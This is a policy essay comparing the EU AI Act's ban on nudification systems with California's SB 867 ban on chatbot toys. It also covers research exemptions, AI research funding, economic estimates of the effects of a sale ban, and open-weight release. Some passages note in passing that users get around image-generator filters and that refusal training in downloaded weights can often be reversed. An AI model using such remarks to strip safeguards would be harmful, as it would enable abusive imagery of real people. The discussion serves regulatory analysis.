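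The other situation concerns systems with some innocent purpose, such as general image generators. Here a regulator has to establish two things:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that comes to light.

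Suppose an inspector uploads holiday photographs to an image editor and asks it to remove the swimsuits. The outcome is clearly reproducible if the editor does so in nine cases out of ten, but not if it does so once and nobody can repeat the result. If the inspector first has to retrain the underlying model on thousands of nude pictures, that is presumably a significant modification, and the original provider is not in breach.

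The safeguards mentioned in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output, but the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. This difference could matter a lot. If users make a million attempts a day and a filter stops 99% of them, 10,000 images still get through. The provider will argue that the filter meets the recital's standard. But a recital can help a court interpret an article and cannot override it, so victims who rely on the article seem to have the better argument.

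In effect, the EU wrote two rules. A dedicated nudification app is unlawful whatever its filters, while a general image generator may stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough. A ban based only on purpose would have been easy to evade, since the maker could rename the app a photo editor and leave the feature in. But under the wider rule, a company cannot be sure in advance that its safeguards are adequate. The standard follows the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough this winter may not be good enough next year.

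The rule is less strict for deployers, who break the law only if they use the system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator to draw mountains does nothing wrong, even if a nude appears by accident, but it breaks the law if its staff get around the filters of a well-protected generator to make a nude image of a celebrity. It makes sense to ask more of the provider because it can test and repair the system, which the agency usually can't do.

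The two laws suggest a rough rule for a general sale ban, though two examples are limited evidence. Liability without knowledge is tolerable when a seller can find out fairly easily whether a product falls under the ban, as a shop can by asking whether a toy bear contains a chatbot. In a general-purpose model, the dangerous ability may be one among thousands, and even the developer may not know it is there. Some test of what the developer could have foreseen seems fairer in that case, and it also gives the developer a reason to look for such abilities.

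### What to leave out

California took its exclusions from the earlier law on chatbot apps. One exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service, business operations, internal research or technical assistance. Another exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss topics such as self-harm or sex. The last exempts stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor produce outputs likely to cause an emotional response.

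Some of these exclusions fit toys poorly. A toy company might claim the last one for a dinosaur-shaped smart speaker, but the toy would then have to retain nothing about a child between conversations and avoid saying anything moving, including most bedtime stories.

The EU's most important exclusion is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. For a system whose purpose is to make intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. An app could easily add a box for users to tick, declaring that this person agrees, but a tick from whoever uploaded the picture would hardly satisfy that.

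Article 5(1b) also does not cover edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing picture. The recitals treat virtual clothes fitting and medical imaging as lawful when no intimate parts are visible or the person has explicitly consented, and they allow for emergencies in which a patient cannot consent. The consent exception does not apply to child sexual abuse material, but a "without right" defence in national law can protect police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. The recitals also state that providers may keep developing the underlying technical capabilities, which fits the Act's wider exclusions for research.

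Drafters can test any exclusion before adding it by imagining the product that a clever lawyer and a clever engineer would design together to fit it. The dinosaur that fits California's exclusion would be a poor toy. An exclusion for "educational" toys would have left a much larger loophole, because the maker of almost any talking bear can claim that it teaches something.

### Penalties and dates

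SB 867 relies on private lawsuits under the chatbot law's enforcement clause. Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to order the seller to stop, and can recover legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. For a single violation, a family that spent $300 on counselling for a child would get $1,000 in damages.

The law does not explain how to count violations. If each bear sold is one violation, a company that sold 10,000 could owe $10 million, but only if someone had suffered an injury from each bear and sued. The courts would have to decide whether a parent suffers an injury merely by paying for an unlawful toy. Selling a toy contaminated with a toxic substance is a misdemeanour in California, so the legislature chose a milder response to toys with chatbots.

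The EU enforces its new AI Act ban with fines. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. Small mid-caps, the next size up, get the lower figure for some other violations but not for breaching this ban.

| Company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
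|---|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €2 million | €140,000 | €140,000 |
| Medium-sized enterprise | €40 million | €2.8 million | €2.8 million |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large company | €1 billion | €70 million | €70 million |

In the table, which uses invented turnovers, the mid-cap could owe more than a third of its annual turnover, while a small firm whose only product generates fake nude images of strangers could owe at most 7%. Such a firm probably has more to fear from national authorities' power, which Euronews also mentions, to pull unsafe AI products from the EU market.

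California's ban, SB 867, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no stated start date or urgency clause, which would have brought it into force at once. Under the state constitution, an ordinary statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period from enactment. The governor signed the bill on 10 September, so the waiting period ends in December. The law repeals itself on 1 January 2031, which matches the four-year moratorium that Padilla announced.

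Shops can therefore sell the toys for Christmas 2026, but from 1 January 2027 they cannot legally hold any for sale. A drafter who thinks this harsh could add a period for selling or returning old stock. The EU amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies until 2 December to comply. It has no exception for older systems either. The European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that Article 5 applies to all AI systems, whenever they were placed on the market.

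The EU ban has no end date, though the Act requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review. The choice between a ban that expires and one that doesn't depends mainly on what should happen if politicians lose interest. In California the toys could be sold again in 2031 even if they were still unsafe, while the EU ban would remain even if better technology had made it unnecessary.

### Five cases under both laws

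A company can offer the same AI as a toy, an app, a free file or an API, or use it only internally. This comparison of the laws assumes that in California the AI is a companion chatbot for children, and in the EU it is an image tool that can undress real people in photographs.

| Form | The chatbot in California | The image tool in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | Unlawful to make or sell | Unlawful to supply, if the bear really contains such a tool |
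| Phone app | Outside SB 867 | Unlawful to supply, paid or free, if it fails the provider test |
| Free download | Outside SB 867 until somebody builds it into a toy | Probably the same as the app, if a business supplies a complete system; less clear for a bare model |
| API | Outside SB 867 for the API supplier, but not for the toy maker | Unlawful to supply, if it fails the provider test |
| Company's own tool | Outside SB 867 unless it is a toy | Unlawful to put into service on the Commission's reading, if it fails the provider test |

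SB 867 was written for toys like the teddy bear Kumma. It covers a toy that "includes" a companion chatbot, but the model behind such a bear may run on a distant server. A court would probably accept that the bear includes the chatbot, since otherwise the law would miss the toys that prompted it. The answer is less clear if the bear is only a loudspeaker for a chatbot app on a parent's phone.

The EU ban on nudification does not cover an ordinary talking bear. It does not cover even Kumma's conversation about kink, which showed no identifiable person. Another prohibition in Article 5, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, might apply, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission uses AI-powered toys as one of its examples. A regulator would have to find that the toy exploited the child's age, materially distorted the child's behaviour,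 and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If a bear only answered a question about matches, its maker would dispute at least that it distorted the child's behaviour.

A phone app with the bear's voice, personality and underlying model is lawful in California because it is not a physical product. It must comply with SB 243, which among other things requires the operator to remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. A child can therefore use a tablet to have the same conversation that the law prohibits in the toy. The EU ban makes no such distinction, and a nudification app is unlawful whether it is paid or free.

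Publishing a model's weights for free download does not violate SB 867, because a file of weights is not a toy. But a hobbyist who downloads them and builds a talking toy rabbit for her daughter has arguably manufactured a toy that includes a companion chatbot, and the law has no exception for home-made toys.

In the EU, whether the prohibition covers a download depends largely on what it contains. Article 5 covers AI *systems*, and the Future of Privacy Forum observes that the Commission's guidelines discuss general-purpose systems but not the models beneath them. Somebody who publishes only weights could therefore argue that they are not yet a system. A complete image program is more clearly a system, and the Act's open-source exclusion does not protect prohibited systems. The recitals mention open-source release when they discuss which corrective measures are reasonable. The outcome may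 then depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining the model probably qualifies. Deleting the line of code that turns on the filter probably does not, and if so, such a filter may not be enough for the provider to comply.

SB 867 does not cover a company that sells API access to a toy maker, because the company isn't selling a toy. The toy maker and the shop are liable instead. The EU ban can apply to both the API supplier and the company that builds an app on its model, each as the provider of its own system. The recitals suggest that a provider that keeps control of its model, as an API supplier does, could monitor how people misuse it. Monitoring is easier through an API than with a downloaded model, so a supplier that watches its customers for abuse has a better chance of showing that its safeguards are adequate.

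Laws differ in how they treat a tool that a company builds for its own use. A chatbot that a California firm builds for its staff is outside the state's ban because it is not a toy, and the business exclusion may apply too. But the California law forbids manufacture and has no exception for testing, so a toy company seems to break it by building even one prototype bear for its own laboratory. In the EU, on the Commission's reading, a film studio that builds an image tool for its own artists puts it into service, so the studio must meet the provider test even though it has no customers. If the tool can undress actors in images and lacks adequate safeguards, the studio breaks the law by putting it into service, even if no artist has misused it.

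## Research under a sale ban: exemptions and money

A research exemption is a clause that leaves research, development or testing outside a prohibition. Without one, a toy company could break the law by building one prototype bear for its own laboratory. An exemption that is too narrow stops universities from publishing their work, while one that is too wide lets a company keep selling by calling its customers research partners. Even a good exemption does not fund research, which the leading AI companies now pay for largely with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers.

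### The European exclusions

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and run purely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Both are in the current text, which *Article 2 Scope* reproduces with the 2026 amendments.

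A company developing its next chatbot can rely on Article 2(8) until it first supplies the chatbot to a customer or, if the Act covers in-house systems, until its own staff start using it for their work. Article 2(6) can protect a system for as long as it runs, but only if science is its sole purpose. A model that answers questions for both a laboratory and the laboratory's customers does not qualify.

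The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo suggests the EU's chemicals regulation as a possible guide, since it also separates scientific research from research aimed at products. In that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take up a whole factory. Applied to AI, this gives two tests, scale and purpose. "Model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it, would pass both. Work on getting more out of the chips that train commercial models would fail the purpose test.

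Pistillo acknowledges that both tests, scale and purpose, have weaknesses. Scale can be misleading because pure science can also be large. One of the best-known papers from the Large Hadron Collider had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is hard to pin down because a company can publish a finding as science and build its next product on it a year later.

A quantity limit like the tonne is still attractive for a sale ban, because an inspector can check a number more easily than a motive. The AI equivalent might be a limit on training compute or on how many people have access. Inspectors could use a limit on users to tell whether a project has turned into a service, but not whether its model is dangerous, since a single user may be enough to cause harm.

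### When publishing counts as supply

Academic AI researchers routinely publish their code and trained models online so that others can check and extend the work, and the main conferences encourage this. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *Position*, argue that doing so can take them outside the AI Act's exclusions. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service, which is different from publishing it, and Article 2(8) stops applying once the system reaches the market, which can happen through a free upload.

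Suppose a doctoral student trains an image model to study how nudification tools work, and uploads it with a small demonstration page. The page probably makes the model count as an AI system, and an open-source licence would not exempt a prohibited system. The student's university could in theory face a fine, though Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first. They worry more that university lawyers will tell researchers to publish nothing.

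A good objection to this reading is that placing on the market requires a *commercial activity*, and the EU's general guide to product rules leaves out occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding answer that "commercial" should have a broad meaning because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety and expressly covers public bodies. The objection seems strong for a student working alone but much weaker for a university laboratory with a corporate partner, a common arrangement in AI research. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked the European Commission to clarify the research exemptions.

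In the meantime, Wernick and Meding suggest some partial remedies. Researchers could publish only the weights, since the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems. They could also declare scientific research as the intended purpose, or restrict other uses in the licence. None of these is certain to work, and a declared purpose would not protect a model whose risks are obvious.

A new statute could state that non-commercial publication of research is not supply. However, the model file is the same whether a student or a company's research department uploads it. A drafter could therefore limit the protection to models below a certain size, and require anyone publishing a larger one to share it only with researchers who identify themselves. This would slow the checking of published results, a real loss to science but probably a tolerable one for a few very large models.

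### Relabelling a product as research

*Avoision* is conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) identifies several opportunities for it in the AI Act's research exemption. A firm could classify market-oriented work as research, keep the results secret, and meanwhile hire scarce researchers and acquire patents. It could also let models or datasets "leak" from the research department into products.

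These are predictions, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act is too new for there to be much evidence of the practice. The incentive they describe is also fairly modest, since by one estimate complying costs at most €400,000 for some systems. A sale ban would put a company's whole revenue at stake, so the incentive to use the exemption would be far greater. A temporary ban would add another reason to use it, because a company could finish its product as "research" and launch it on the day the ban expired.

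Whaling is a historical example of a research exemption. International rules let countries kill whales for science, and Japan killed about 330 a year under that exemption. The whaling convention also required governments to process the carcasses, so the meat could be sold. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme because the number of whales it planned to kill was not reasonable in relation to its scientific aims. Comparing the scale of an activity with its scientific aims is a useful test for AI too. For example, if 5,000 bank employees use a model every day for a study that is four pages long, the bank is using the model more than the study needs.

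A research exemption can be too narrow to be useful, as American patent law shows. American courts recognise a defence for experimental use, but in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) an appeals court interpreted it so narrowly that it covers little ordinary university research. The judges reasoned that such research furthers the university's business of teaching students and attracting grants. A sale ban that exempted only research with no benefit to the institution would exempt almost no researchers.

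Yew and colleagues recommend that technical standards add criteria to the Act's exemptions. A sale ban could include the criteria in the statute itself.

| Problem | Possible wording | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay as "research partners" | No payment for access, in money or in kind, beyond the cost of running the model | Companies and universities find it harder to share costs |
| A "pilot study" has thousands of users | A limit on users and duration, which a regulator may raise if the research question requires it | Honest large studies have to wait for approval |
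| A research model ends up in a product | The exemption ends for the model and anything trained from its outputs | Inspectors may not be able to trace the outputs |
| Nobody outside learns the results | Registration before the project and publication after it | Dangerous findings need a separate rule |
| A university wants to study a commercial model | Permission to supply approved researchers | Somebody has to approve them |

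The research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act covers only systems "specifically developed" for science, but the models that outside researchers most need to study were developed for customers. Copying this wording into a general sale ban could protect a company's own experiments while denying access to the academics who check its claims.

### What the money pays for now

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 shows how closely sales and research are connected. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times the figure for the same period of 2025. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the industry's two largest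 sellers of model access, at about $100 billion in July, a figure scaled up to a year from a shorter period.

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and he estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. OpenAI seems to have had a similar split in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and $2 billion on running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training of models that OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

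Anthropic earned $16.3 billion using less than $3 billion worth of computing to serve customers, and could spend much of the difference on research. According to an estimate cited by R&D World, its gross margin on running its models also rose from 38% to more than 70%.

Investors have also provided a great deal of money. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In May 2026 it raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Buntz, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March.

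If Anthropic's sales stopped, the $122 billion that Tully reports it holds in cash and short-term investments would last about five years. This estimate assumes that Anthropic would stop running computing for customers but otherwise keep spending at the rate of the first half of 2026. Its adjusted costs in those six months were about $14.7 billion, or about $12 billion without the computing for customers.

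Anthropic's spending will not stay at that pace. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, including $441 billion (70%) that the company cannot cancel. Other counts of the total range from $518 billion in Almazora's headline to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's reading. On Tully's figures, the binding contracts alone are more than three times the cash.

Those contracts could cause a ban to increase research computing at first. A developer that still has to pay for computers it can no longer use to serve customers may use them for research instead. If a third of its computing had served customers and the rest was already doing research, its research computing could rise by half on the day the ban began. The increase would last until the money ran out or the suppliers agreed to take the machines back. Whether a sale ban slows research immediately therefore depends partly on who has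 to pay for the idle chips.

### Who would pay instead

Investors might keep funding AI laboratories under a sale ban if they expected sales to become legal later. They have already funded one with no product, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company announced that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, which would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and its reported valuation was $32 billion.

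This is a precedent, but a small one. At Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, $3 billion would pay for two months of computing. Investors also presumably expected the company to sell something eventually. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan might change, partly because he saw value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually. A sale ban would take that choice away from him. It would also test investors' patience in a way that his company has not, because the company chose not to have a product and could change course whenever he liked.

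A five-year ban would affect investment less than a permanent one, because some investors would treat it as a delay, particularly if they thought the first company to sell after it ended would win most of the market.

Governments could fund some of the research that commercial sales now pay for. The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a sale ban with the same exclusion would let developers keep selling to governments for those purposes. So far, armed forces have been minor customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave four AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now earns that much in little more than a day. Still, governments have financed enormous technical projects when they thought their security depended on them, and a ban on civilian sales might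 lead some governments to fund AI for the same reason. Research would then continue with less publicity and more focus on weapons.

Philanthropy is much too small to replace the companies' revenue. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety, planned in early 2025 to spend about $40 million on a round of technical safety research, which is less than half a percent of Anthropic's computing bill for six months. Philanthropy could still keep a good number of safety researchers employed, because they cost far less than training runs.

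The most awkward source of money for a sale ban is a company's own profitable use of AI. A ban on selling AI doesn't forbid selling a drug, a chip or ordinary software that AI helped to design. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improved Google's data centres, its chip design and the training of its own models. Google can pay for such work from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business, so a sale ban might mainly move research from companies that depend on selling models to companies that don't.

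Anthropic's strategy depends partly on using its AI internally. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, investors are betting on work that a sale ban would leave lawful, but they would still need a way to earn money from the result.

### A public laboratory

Some proposals would replace commercial laboratories altogether. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single international laboratory be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Act now presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Narrower AI could continue elsewhere, and members would share the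 benefits of the laboratory's discoveries.

This is a ban on private development, so it goes well beyond a sale ban. It addresses a problem that a sale ban leaves open, because it gives researchers somewhere to work and provides government funding in place of customers' money. The laboratory would try to make models safe at existing levels of ability before building stronger ones, and would stop if it couldn't.

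Hausenloy and colleagues concede that one centre might produce safety research more slowly than many competing groups, and that the computing limit would have to be lowered over time as algorithms improve. Admitting more countries would also make secrets harder to keep. They don't discuss whether governments would agree to any of this.

A public AI laboratory would be expensive by the standards of international science. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many such proposals draw on, has an annual budget of somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs. Anthropic spent several times that on computing in half a year. A public laboratory could choose to spend less, but only if the ban on everyone else worked and left it with no rivals to beat.

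### What economists have measured

Economists have studied how research responds to market size, mostly in medicine. Cause and effect are hard to separate because the prospect of many buyers may attract research on a disease, but successful research may also increase the number of people who buy a treatment.

Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). They worked out which age groups used each category of drug and how much those groups grew or shrank over about three decades. As the baby boomers reached middle age, for instance, the market for drugs used in middle age grew for reasons no drug company could influence. A 1% larger potential market brought roughly 4% to 6% more new drugs in that category.

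In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Amy Finkelstein studied three changes in American policy that made certain vaccines more profitable: a 1986 law that protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccinations. She compared the diseases these policies affected with similar diseases they did not. The number of new clinical trials per year rose about two and a half times. She estimated that each additional dollar of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents more research spending a year. There was little sign of more early-stage research, so companies seem to have mostly developed existing ideas.

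Finkelstein's study suggests that losing AI revenue might hurt late development more than basic research. Her estimate of 6 cents of research lost per dollar of lost revenue is probably too low for AI. Applied to the $100 billion of annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, it implies a loss of only $6 billion of research a year. Anthropic already spends more than 27 cents of each dollar of revenue on research computing, excluding researchers' pay.

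Later work also found an effect of a different size from Acemoglu and Linn's. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used sales data from many countries and found that a 1% larger market led to roughly 0.23% more new drugs.

### An illustrative estimate

These percentages are *elasticities*, the percentage change in research for a 1% change in the market. If the elasticity *e* stays constant and a ban leaves a share *s* of the expected market, the share of research that remains is *s* raised to the power *e*.

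If a ban on AI sales leaves a fifth of the market, made up of military contracts, customers abroad and the hope of selling again later, the fall in research depends on its elasticity with respect to market size. With an elasticity of 1, research falls by 80%. With Dubois and colleagues' elasticity of 0.23, it falls by 31%, since 0.2 to the power 0.23 is about 0.69. With an elasticity of 4, almost no research is left. The table shows the fall in research for three invented values of *s*.

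| Share of the expected market that remains | Elasticity 0.23 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 15% | 50% | 94% |
| A fifth | 31% | 80% | More than 99% |
| A twentieth | 50% | 95% | More than 99% |

The table's range is so wide that it is mainly useful as a warning against relying on any single estimate. The results also depend on the formula, which makes research fall to zero when *s* is zero, whatever the elasticity. A straight-line formula is worse, because if research fell by 4% for every 1% of the market lost, losing a quarter of the market would end all research, and losing the whole market would reduce it by an impossible 400%.

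A deeper reason to distrust these estimates for a total ban is that the studies measured moderate changes in markets that continued to exist. A drug company whose market shrinks can move its chemists to another disease, and such moves may explain part of the large effect that Acemoglu and Linn found. Similarly, if chatbot toys were banned, the engineers could build something else. If a law banned the sale of nearly all advanced AI, they would have fewer places to go and more reason to wait or look for another sponsor.

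Frontier research also requires large individual projects, so a company that loses half its money might stop training the largest models altogether rather than scale them down by half. On the other hand, government funding and profits from using AI in-house could limit the fall in research, an effect that studies of drug sales would not show. The medical evidence is a reasonable guide to the direction of a narrow, temporary ban's effect, and perhaps a rough guide to its size. For a general ban, it supports little more than the direction.

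### Stem cells and the researchers who had other money

American stem cell policy is a closer parallel in one way, because it restricted research funding without banning the research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new ones.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect by comparing how often American and foreign scientists cited the field's founding papers with how often both groups cited similar papers in other areas. American research fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall in the first few years. Scientists at elite institutions and those with collaborators abroad led the recovery.

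A sale ban would remove private revenue and leave public money alone, the reverse of what happened in 2001. Researchers could still plausibly respond as they did then, according to what other support they had. A famous laboratory can find a donor or a foreign partner, which a small university group often can't. After a few years, total research might look healthier than expected even though fewer institutions were doing it. That would matter for safety because independent checking needs many groups with different sponsors.

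### Capabilities, safety and academic access

Research that makes models more capable is the most expensive kind, so lost revenue threatens it most directly in the long run. But militaries, rich parent companies and speculative investors would also be more willing to fund it than any other kind.

Safety research needs less computing but depends on access. Studying how a model reaches its answers usually requires its weights, and testing the strongest models requires permission from the companies that have them. Those companies do much of the research themselves, and they fund it partly to prepare products for customers. A company with no customers might therefore cut its safety team early, or it might give the team more time because there is no launch date to meet, as Safe Superintelligence hoped. We have very little evidence about which is more common, since hardly any leading laboratory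 has worked without a product in view.

Academics would notice a sale ban first. Universities pay for API access to study hosted models, so a strict ban would end those studies immediately, even if their grants continued. Academics could still download older or weaker open models, if those remained lawful, but findings about them might not apply to the systems the ban was meant to control. Exempting supply to approved researchers would cost companies very little and keep at least some outsiders informed about those systems.

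Whether a fall in funding reduces risk depends on which work slows down more. It could help if dangerous abilities arrive later and regulators and safety researchers use the extra years. Buntz quotes a statement from Anthropic that it would be "good for the world to have the option to slow" development. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to act together. A law that stopped all domestic companies from selling would remove one of the pressures that make a joint slowdown difficult, but it would do nothing about rivals abroad or a race to use AI internally.

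On the pessimistic reading, safety checking loses money and access first. Capability research continues on computers the companies have already paid for, while academics who might have found faults lose their accounts. This seems more likely in the first year or two of an unprepared ban, given Anthropic's cash and contracts. The optimistic reading becomes more plausible over a longer period, because the $122 billion will run out if governments and in-house profits don't replace it. A legislature can make the pessimistic outcome less likely by publicly funding safety research and securing researchers' access before the ban starts. Both cost little compared with a training run, and rebuilding a disbanded safety team would take years.

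## Open release when selling is forbidden

A company that may not sell a model can still give it away, unless the ban also covers free supply. Downloaded copies are harder to monitor and recall than a hosted model, but a ban that covered every free release would also stop a student from posting an experiment online. The drafter has to choose whether to exempt all free releases, exempt only non-commercial ones, or cover all public releases.

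### What a developer would do next

Suppose a company has spent $200 million training a model, and a ban on sales takes effect the week before the company planned to open its API.

If the law exempts everything free, a company that sold access to its model may well publish the weights. Before the ban, it had good reason to keep them secret because a competitor could use them to sell the same service for less. The ban would mostly remove that reason, and publishing would keep the company's name in front of engineers and investors until the ban ended. A ban meant to reduce risk could therefore turn a hosted model into an open-weight one. The company might instead run a free chatbot with advertisements, which it could switch off if something went wrong. If it had published the weights, it could only take down its own download page and ask other websites to do the same. A drafter who wants to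 allow free supply could exempt free hosted access but not published weights.

If the law exempts only non-commercial releases, the company's lawyers would probably advise against publishing, since few people would believe that a business spent $200 million without a commercial aim. The company could donate the model to a foundation and let the foundation publish it. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the exemption depend on who trained the model as well as who publishes it. Most of the models still released would come from academics and hobbyists, and these are usually weaker than commercial models but no easier to recall.

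If the law covers all public release, the company would keep the model in-house, perhaps sharing it privately with a few partners. It might also set up a foreign subsidiary to train and publish the next one. Nobody would have to recall the first model, because the public would never have had it, but older models are already on many private computers. The law would have to specify whether uploading an old model again counts as a release. If it does, websites that host models would have to delete much of what they hold, and university researchers would lose much of their material. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

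### Free but commercial

A developer can make money from a model without charging for it. A bank that downloads a free model may pay the developer to install and maintain it, and other customers may pay to use the developer's own hosted copy. A company with other income can also give a model away so that its rivals find it hard to charge for theirs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread worry that good, cheap open models will make AI a commodity and be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. A company that earns its money from advertising might welcome that. When Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2024 why Meta published its Llama models, he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

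Some developers let anyone download a model but charge certain users for it. The Chinese start-up Moonshot requires businesses and other large-scale users of its Kimi K3 model to get a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). 钛媒体's *免费的代价* ("The Price of Free") describes open-source licences as a new way for Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, to charge customers abroad.

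| What the developer does | If the law exempts everything free | If the law exempts only non-commercial free release |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes weights and sells support | Lawful, unless the ban also covers the support | Probably unlawful |
| Publishes weights and sells hosted access to the same model | The download is lawful, the hosted access is not | Probably unlawful |
| Runs a free chatbot with advertisements | Lawful | Unlawful |
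| Publishes weights to weaken a rival | Lawful | Arguable |
| Publishes weights but charges large companies for a licence | Lawful only for users who pay nothing | Unlawful |
| Publishes a university's research model | Lawful | Lawful, with some doubt if a company paid for the work |

Undercutting is hard to judge because a court would have to find out why the company gave the model away. A drafter can avoid this question by denying the exemption to any business above a certain size.

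### The European exclusion for open source

Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The Act still applies if somebody places such a system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or as one that falls under the prohibitions in Article 5 or under Article 50, which among other things requires labels on deepfakes. A company that supplies a nudification app therefore cannot avoid the Act by making the app open source. The exclusion depends mainly on what the system does, and only partly on how its developer makes money.

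Recital 103 of the Act comes close to defining a non-commercial release. Under it, the open-source exceptions do not cover AI components that a developer charges for or otherwise "monetises", which includes selling technical support or other services and most uses of personal data. Posting a component in an open repository does not by itself count as monetising. A developer that sells support for its free model would therefore lose the exceptions, but a company that gives a model away only to hurt a rival would apparently keep them.

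The 2026 ban on nudification systems also deals with the period after release. Providers of general image generators need adequate safeguards, and recital 12 of the European Union regulation that added the ban gives examples. Only some of these still work after someone downloads the model. If the developer removes nude pictures from the training data, every copy of the model was trained without them. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, also carries over in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. Request filters and abuse detection are weaker still, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

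Under recital 12, when users get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given its "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The recital does not specify what the provider should do once others have copies. A regulator could reasonably expect the provider to withdraw the faulty download, publish a repaired version and warn websites that hold copies, but could hardly expect it to retrieve those copies.

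A provider that releases a system openly may have lighter duties after release, which makes the safeguards before release more important. The recital mentions open source only in connection with corrections, so a provider cannot count on a lower standard of prevention.

### Who pays for open models

Open models account for a much larger share of AI use than of revenue. Mozilla announced in July that open models had roughly a third of real-world use, while the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing the same research, puts the share at 20% of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Both give open models 4% of revenue. The Chinese business report *中国大模型，不想只卖API了* (李, 2026) has similar figures for companies' AI use from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, with open models at 19% of tokens and 4% of spending. On Menlo's numbers, companies pay less than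 a fifth as much per token for open models as for closed ones.

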